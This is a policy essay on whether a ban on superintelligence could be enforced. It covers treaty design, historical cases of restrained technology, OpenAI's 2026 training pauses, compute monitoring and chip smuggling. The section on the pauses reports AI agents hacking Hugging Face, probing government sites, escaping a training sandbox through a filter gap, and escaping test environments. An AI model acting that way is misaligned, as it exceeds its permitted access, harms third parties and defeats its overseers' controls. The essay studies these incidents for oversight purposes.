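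This brings back much of the difficulty that a rule about chips was supposed to avoid. Advocates of chip controls have ended up wanting to restrict the pursuit of knowledge, as Joy did. In the United States, such restrictions would also face the rule against prior restraint. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. But they acknowledge that no court has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

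AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, which gives enforcers some help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone working in hiding often couldn't tell which discoveries mattered.

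### How many people the law would deter

A research ban would depend mostly on people choosing to obey it. *Why a research ban?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. Its guess is that a law against publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

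Neither guess comes from data, and they measure different things. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If 99.9% of them obeyed a ban, 70 would not, and their effect would depend on who they were and what machines they had. Scher's figure is more useful because it concerns the research itself. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the limit of 16 H100s would take 25 years to shrink to one H100 if a tenth of the effort continued, and 250 years if a hundredth did. Progress might slow less than that, because the people who carried on could drop their weakest projects first, or more, because they could no longer learn from published papers.

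Some laws deter far fewer people. Branwen mentions online file sharing, which continued despite a long legal campaign against it. But someone who downloads a song gets it at once, alone and at home, whereas a frontier researcher needs colleagues, a salary and very expensive machines. Companies have even more to lose, because a prosecutor can easily find them and their investors would leave. A 90% fall in private research therefore seems believable. Criminal law would do little to stop a government from running its own secret programme, though, because that government would control the police.

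Deterrence also works only on people, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed leaving existing models running because those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If newer ones can, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that this is much harder because finished models need so few chips to run. Every capable model that companies release before a ban therefore makes the ban harder to enforce.

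### Countries that stay outside

Treaty members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that had not joined. Scher and colleagues present this as an incentive as well as a punishment, since any country that wanted the chips could get them by accepting inspectors. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts by others to police outsiders, but would not have to make such efforts themselves.

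If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the outsider's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, including the Stuxnet computer worm and the air strikes of June 2025.

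These threats might work on a small country with a few large data centres. They would be much less believable against countries with nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, whose compliance matters most. The draft also requires the whole Executive Council to agree to any short-notice inspection of a suspected site. At first the council consists of only those two countries, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Both would continue to spy on each other, and a veto would look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

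A member could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger options left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

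### The American bill

The draft treaty leaves criminal penalties to each country. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would create them in the United States. Anyone who tried to violate or get round its prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the law, approve advanced systems before anyone deployed them, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

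The bill would ban two kinds of system. The first has broad human-level abilities, which is why Reason argued that the bill would cover today's models. The second could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. Accounts of the first category differ. The sponsors' summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the definition as covering systems that exceed human abilities. The difference would matter in court, because developing a model exactly as capable as a person would be a crime under the first wording but not the second.

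Both wordings concern what a system can do, and the summary contains no compute threshold. A developer might not know whether a training run was illegal until it had finished, and prosecutors would have to prove what the model could do. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who trains above its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The new department could write a similar rule for American companies.

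An American law could not stop anyone abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would therefore make it official policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against foreign development.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree on much milder rules. But several employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support matters for enforcement as well as for votes, because a company would find it hard to hide a forbidden project from staff who thought it might kill them.

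### The call for a treaty

Miotti (2026) made a similar case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine Persuasion. He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then negotiate a treaty on the principle of "trust but verify". Treaty members would respond to non-members with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Like MIRI, he relies on TSMC, ASML and Nvidia as chokepoints, and he thinks the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years.

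Miotti mentions in passing his best evidence that governments can act quickly. After Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it or Mythos, the more powerful model it was based on. Anthropic had to disable both, so an existing law was enough to make a leading company withdraw its best products. But the order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own computers.

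His comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. He answers doubts about cooperation by noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may explain this as much as treaties do. A treaty against superintelligence would also have to prevent countries from building it at all, and efforts to do that with nuclear weapons have failed several times.

Support for a prohibition crosses party lines. Miotti's list of people who called for one in 2025 includes Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for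 such limits, and its figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The poll is also weak evidence of how many would still support a ban after living with its drawbacks for ten years.

### Would enforcement need intolerable surveillance?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the situation that critics of a ban fear in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the method would not be enough, because one person in a million might still use it. Governments would have to stop nearly everyone who tried, everywhere. Bostrom imagined making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, which computers and officials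 would monitor. He recognised that a tyrant could use the same system.

A ban might need something like this if anyone could build superintelligence on a laptop, but advocates reply that nobody can yet. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, also from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban today could be no more invasive than controls on nuclear technology, because frontier AI needs so many chips and so much electricity. It accepts that a laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so it calls for stopping improvements in both now. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* suggests a limit of eight unmonitored H100s, half the number in the MIRI draft, and concedes that this would hamper a few people with interesting projects.

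Scher and colleagues add that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more than a ban does, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else will weigh the certain harm of the new powers against a speculative danger.

The burden would also fall mainly on AI researchers, while most people would notice little. Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers were obeying, including monitoring software on their work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, though he says that some may prove undesirable. Unlike intelligence officers, who accept similar checks when they take the job, a university lecturer who studies machine learning never agreed to them. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks it reasonable to estimate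 that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research.

That number would stay small only if the research ban worked. If better methods kept appearing, governments would have to extend their monitoring from laboratories to anyone with a powerful computer. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and say it would be morally wrong to try.

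## The case that only narrow or temporary restraint works

Koonin disagrees with the MIRI treaty about whether anyone could enforce a ban, but the question for both is whether restraint would hold everywhere for as long as necessary. Other writers set a lower standard. They point out that governments and professions have often slowed a valuable technology, limited it to certain uses or kept it out of particular countries, without suppressing it everywhere for good. Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment was an early version of this view. Most of the evidence for it comes from the history of other technologies, but AI companies began to provide some in 2026.

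### Three technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts collects cases where people could have gained a lot from a technology but held off because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger described three of them in a series titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023).

One is geoengineering, specifically putting fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that by mid-century it could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in damage worldwide. No country has tried it. Until 2006 climate scientists had a taboo against publishing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the annual number had passed 50.

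Between 2010 and 2023 researchers tried to arrange two outdoor solar geoengineering experiments, and neither took place. Environmental groups lobbied advisory committees and governments against them, and public funders rarely support such work because most climate scientists oppose it. But Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes how a startup called Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. The launch was too small to cool the planet, but it shows that a scientific taboo does little to restrain an entrepreneur who doesn't need a research grant.

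Heninger's AI Impacts study of nuclear power compares four countries:

| Country | What happened | Estimated yearly cost of holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | The government embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, and reactors came to supply 70% of the country's electricity | None |
| United States | Safety rules made reactors so expensive that builders started none between 1978 and 2013 | $16 billion, plus thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution |
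| Germany | Builders started no reactors after 1982, and the government decided to close the existing ones after the Fukushima accident of 2011 | $3.4 billion and 1,100 early deaths, from closing half the plants |
| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% rejected its return in 2011 | €1.8 billion |

The United States restrained nuclear power without banning it. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction. Heninger's colleague Korzekwa adds in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) that this effect reinforced itself. Engineers usually learn to build something more cheaply as they build more of it, so when utilities ordered fewer reactors, that learning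 stopped.

The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which doctors give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This requires fewer people and less time than waiting for volunteers to catch the disease naturally. After scandals over unethical research, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, committees that decide whether a study on people is ethical. The boards slowed challenge trials but did not stop them, and have approved dozens. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered, but researchers ran the first Covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. In his AI Impacts study, Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, saving the United States alone $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

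Review boards can resist this much pressure because they gain nothing by giving in. They get blamed if a study they approved goes wrong but get little praise if it succeeds, and researchers cannot appeal the boards' decisions. Korzekwa suggests a similar arrangement might be worth considering for AI.

### Preventing inventions and preventing copies

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation. Most of an industry's inventions come from one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and customers have gathered over many years. If regulation destroys such a cluster, the cluster typically does not reassemble abroad. Once someone has built a technology, however, other countries know that it works and can copy the design.

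Heninger's best example is nuclear reactors. American rules did not apply in China or South Korea, yet countries that build reactors today still use designs developed before 1970. American restraint therefore seems to have slowed invention worldwide, while other countries kept building existing designs. Heninger also argues that, of the countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and France developed them independently. That count is debatable because the Soviet Union used stolen designs but also had excellent physicists of its own.

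Most of the pauses he found lasted about 50 years, and none required a police state. He offers this as a reply to people who think only a world government could stop AI for long.

If Heninger is right, a ban is much more likely to work against models that nobody has trained yet than against those already in circulation. But AI has at least two clusters, one American and one Chinese, so regulation that destroyed the American one would leave the Chinese one able to take its place. Others can also copy AI inventions unusually quickly, because a company can publish a model's weights on the day it finishes training. Heninger recognises that software spreads easily but argues that governments could still regulate the hardware. He also expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries.

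Korzekwa argues that a policy as successful as the restraint on nuclear power would still fail if a single AI system could endanger everyone. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing most plants removes most of the danger. A similar policy for AI might buy time, but that would help only if people used the time to make the system safe.

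### Do these cases show that restraint works?

AI Impacts chose its cases because restraint had succeeded. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding possible examples by brainstorming, reading and asking around. The cases can disprove the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, but they cannot give the odds of success because they leave out the attempts that failed.

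The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has gathered a larger collection of candidate cases and describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He thinks historians undercount restraint because people remember the weapons that countries built, but give little attention to cancelled projects and later assume they would never have worked. This is plausible, but historians also tend to forget calls for restraint that nobody heeded, so it is hard to know whether the record understates or overstates how often restraint succeeds.

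In many of Maas's cases, there was also nobody deciding to avoid a danger. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for 5,000 years, apparently because nobody thought of it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas acknowledges these mixed motives, and finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only "a few cases".

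His figures on nuclear weapons are more useful because they include failures of restraint. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so roughly three-quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. But some of these had hardly begun, and several of the governments that gave up were American allies, whose protection by the United States gave them much of the security they had wanted from a bomb.

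One of Maas's cases concerns AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. It could do so because it was paying for the work. Maas finds that countries have held back most readily when one institution was in charge of a technology, when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, or when the public was hostile. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. Frontier developers, for example, can sell each model while they train the next.

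#### Who would have gained

People may also have given up less money than it seems. Heninger calculates his $16 billion for the United States by assuming that reactors replaced other sources for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, and saved $20 on each megawatt-hour. That saving is relative to coal, and he finds almost none relative to natural gas. By 2022 coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity, so reactors would have had to replace nearly all of it to save that much. A white paper from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER 2026), which wants to end subsidies for the industry, attributes nuclear power's failure to compete to technological complexity as well as government policy. If this is right, regulators were partly restricting a technology that few utilities wanted to buy.

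Geoengineering has a similar problem. The world might gain trillions of dollars, but Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain a net of around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation, because it is unclear who could have collected the benefits.

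AI companies can earn money by charging for access. A commenter on Heninger's LessWrong forum post, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, said that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. He therefore expected politicians to find AI harder to regulate than nuclear power. Demand for AI is now weakening the restraint on reactors too. In *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, the AI Now Institute objects to the US government fast-tracking nuclear projects to supply data centres.

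#### What people used instead

Restraint is also easier when people have another way to get what they want. Countries that gave up reactors burned coal and gas, and a coastal city can build a sea wall for no more than geoengineering would cost. Vaccine makers could run ordinary trials instead of intentionally infecting volunteers. Kirsten Lyke, an infectious disease specialist quoted in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, noted that American researchers were able to enrol 30,000 to 40,000 people for each vaccine.

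Using ordinary trials instead of challenge trials may have delayed the vaccines very little. Heninger estimates a delay of two months, assuming that researchers could have been ready for challenge trials by July 2020, but he also writes that preparations take at least eight months. If researchers had started in mid-January 2020, when the virus's genetic sequence had just become public, they would have been ready in mid-September and had results in mid-November, just before Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial on 18 November. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study with a higher estimate, that challenge trials would have saved between one and eight months. In any case, the review boards delayed one method of testing vaccines and never tried to stop the vaccines themselves.

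Radiologists could keep using their specialised software if frontier AI were banned. But a company that wanted one system to do most kinds of office work would have nothing comparable to buy, so it would have more reason to resist the ban than electricity companies had to fight for reactors.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies have also restrained themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have dangerous hacking abilities. On 18 August it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, often while using tools that let it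 act on other computers.

The pause was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's engineers used the time to isolate training from the internet more securely and extend automated monitoring, then restarted jobs one at a time as each met the new standard. The monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI still kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September the company had released GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

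On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI permanently stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

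OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026), in environments with no internet connection. By then it had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for a more lasting rule, which would require developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI also expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

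Anthropic stopped less of its work after its own models escaped from test environments. Beijing Business Today reported that the company paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

In these episodes, OpenAI stopped its most important work without waiting for its rivals, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes any halt impossible. They also show that a frontier developer can find and stop its own large runs within days, as a ban would require every company to do.

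But a long compulsory ban would require much more restraint. Eleven days is about 6% of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated, so OpenAI risked little by stopping. It kept its staff, chips and income from customers, and it could meet its own condition for restarting by repairing and testing a filter. Nobody at the company had any reason to cheat. Under a ban with no end date, researchers would look for other jobs, investors would want the chips put to use, and anyone who carried on in secret might gain a large advantage, all pressures that the pauses did not test. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, whereas the review boards that slowed challenge trials had no stake in the vaccines. The geneticists who postponed some experiments in the 1970s were closer to OpenAI's position, because they too were restraining their own work.

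### Offers to slow down together

The companies say they would do more if they could act jointly. In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering a slowdown and might coordinate it with other laboratories, though he was unsure they would all agree. When Fortune asked why he did not meet the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and Google DeepMind to make a plan, he answered, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that developers "must slow the pace" and that this would take coordination across the American industry and some kind of international pact. Bloomberg reported that Altman accepted that a slower pace would have a downside (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

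If these offers are sincere, the race is what game theorists call an assurance game. Each side would rather stop if the others did, and races only because it is not confident that they would. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma that Miller described, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspectors would have an easier job in an assurance game, because they would mainly have to reassure companies that already wanted to comply. But a company that intended to keep racing would have good reason to make the same offer, since it would not have to do anything until the others accepted. One important competitor's refusal may also be enough to keep the rest racing, and Zuckerberg has already opposed a slowdown.

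On 30 November, OpenAI made its offer more specific in *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that developers should keep building smarter systems. Before passing each of a series of thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the plan does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Until it does, a company could accept the plan without knowing whether it would ever have to stop.

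American competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Even if the subscribers lose, the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing details with each other.

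Antitrust law is a much smaller problem for a compulsory ban than for a voluntary pact. If Congress ordered every developer to stop, the companies would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement among themselves. But the government would have to be willing to give the order, and in the week of OpenAI's second pause Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

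## Whether AI development can be seen from outside

A government that ordered developers to stop would have to find out who had disobeyed. A laptop manages perhaps 10^12 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European Union's threshold, would take it about three million years. This weakens the sceptics' argument that a government couldn't find violators because billions of people own a computer.

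Developers use AI chips instead. A chip such as the H100 multiplies and adds thousands of numbers at once, has fast memory mounted beside the processor, and exchanges results with other chips so quickly that thousands of them can work as one machine. American export rules already distinguish these chips from others by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists a TPP of about 15,800 for a chip with the specifications of Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect treaty inspectors to use a similar threshold and ignore chips below it, which would exempt phones and most office computers.

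### How big a training run is

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds (one chip working for one second), which a developer can divide among any number of chips:

| H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Power the chips draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | About 1,000 years | 5.6 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | About 290 days | 7 megawatts |
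| 100,000 | About 29 days | 70 megawatts |

These power figures assume 0.7 kilowatts per chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a January 2026 estimate of over 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, drawing over 10 gigawatts, which fits that assumption. The chips use about 49 gigawatt-hours for the run, however many share the work, and cooling and other equipment can double that.

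Eight chips draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, but training on them would take about 1,000 years. A run on 100,000 chips draws 70 megawatts, roughly what 60,000 American homes use, so the owner needs a contract with an electricity company and a large cooling plant. Training used to be less conspicuous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM, a language model that a public research project trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The run on 100,000 chips would use more than 450 times as much.

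Running a finished model still takes only one server. Barnett puts the size of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which just fits in the memory of eight H200s with 141 gigabytes each. They draw 5.6 kilowatts, the same as the eight H100s.

Newer chips also do more work per watt. The most powerful one in MUFG's comparison has nearly four times the TPP of the H200 and twice its power rating, so a run of a given size could soon need about half the electricity.

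### Who makes the chips and where they are

*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% if one counts chips instead of computing power, because Chinese companies rely more on slower ones.

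Epoch AI, a small research group with no inspectors, used customs records to estimate where advanced AI chips went. It could do this because companies in Taiwan package nearly all of these chips, so most of them cross the same border on their way to a buyer. Governments with access to the manufacturers' order books could make much better estimates.

Packaging joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI tracks it as one of three inputs for the leading chip designers, along with TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also does the packaging in these estimates, so monitors at that one company could count the processors twice, once when it made them and again when it assembled the finished chips.

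China is slowly building its own supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Monitors would need to track other suppliers besides Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* equates them to 2 million Nvidia H100s.

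Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so most of the chips that matter do not seem too widely distributed to control. But the other 29% is more than 4 million H100-equivalents, over forty times what the 29-day run requires. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also been doubling about every nine months, so the number of chips outside the big companies can grow even as their share shrinks. Barnett makes this point about untracked hardware in general, arguing that a ban could fail because of the absolute number of hidden chips, even if they were a tiny fraction of the total.

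Outsiders know least about AI development in China, the country whose compliance matters most to Washington. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and because China publishes little about its infrastructure. It leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters. Barnett expects some governments to refuse to declare the chips in their military data centres, and others might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect.

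### What inspectors could learn at a data centre

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A hidden building may be hard to spot, and one training run could be split across several modest buildings, but the chips are all made in a few places. Inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

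Koonin objected that inspectors could find a data centre and still not know what its computers were doing. Measurements from outside reveal little about this. Satellites with infrared cameras can detect a large site's heat, and electricity use roughly indicates how much computing the site does. But Ansari notes that a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way as a training run, and he found no published study of how often inspectors would mistake one for the other.

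Researchers have done better with measurements from inside the site. They trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use, network traffic and how hard the chips were working, and it was right 95% of the time. The operators in that work were not trying to fool anyone, but even then, 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if most jobs were legal. Suppose inspectors checked 1,000 jobs, ten of them were forbidden training runs, and the software was equally accurate on legal and forbidden jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs but also flag about 50 legal jobs, so five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could still use it to decide which jobs to ask about.

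They could also ask the operator to account for the site's time. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them. The operator could rule out such a run by proving that the site spent just a tenth of the month on other work. Small runs are much harder to rule out. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, takes about 0.7 million chip-hours, or 1% of the month's total, so the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time.

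Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the necessary information, including which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates these records as ready for regulators to use, though they don't cover companies that own their chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors check an operator's account by re-running a sample of the declared jobs. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for this not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve.

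#### Chips that report on themselves

Many proposals would build the monitoring into the hardware. A chip could show roughly where it was by answering signals from servers at known locations, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. It could also count its own operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a chip could stop when it reached a fixed limit. The paper calls the whole scheme a "Compute Pause Button" and acknowledges that not all of it is ready.

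The circuits would be small. One design that Ansari describes repeats a security block of fewer than 40,000 transistors 10,000 times across a chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. H100s already have counters for their operations, but Nvidia built these to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get enough of them into use. A government that started today could expect to have enough in use between 2032 and 2034.

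The hardware methods that a treaty would need most are the least ready of the 20 Ansari examined. He argues that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering, since no chip can resist every attack by a state. The IAEA relies on the same principle when it seals nuclear equipment. The seals don't stop anyone, but inspectors who find a broken one know to look further. This standard seems right, although it assumes that inspectors can return to check.

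### Smuggled chips

The best real test of chip enforcement is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

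The estimate combines two approaches. First, Epoch AI's researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had publicly reported as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They assumed that outsiders had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling. This gave about 530,000. Second, they estimated how many vendors were selling smuggled chips inside China and how many each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both draw on some of the same cases, so they do not fully confirm each other.

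Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, says the gap is consistent with smuggling, which is a fair reading but not proof. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the problem.

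Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In the biggest, the Justice Department charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. According to the indictment, $510 million of it reached China in April and May 2025. A smaller case, over about 1,800 H100s, ended in a plea deal. Investigators have also looked at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia located about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Nobody has proved in court where the rest went.

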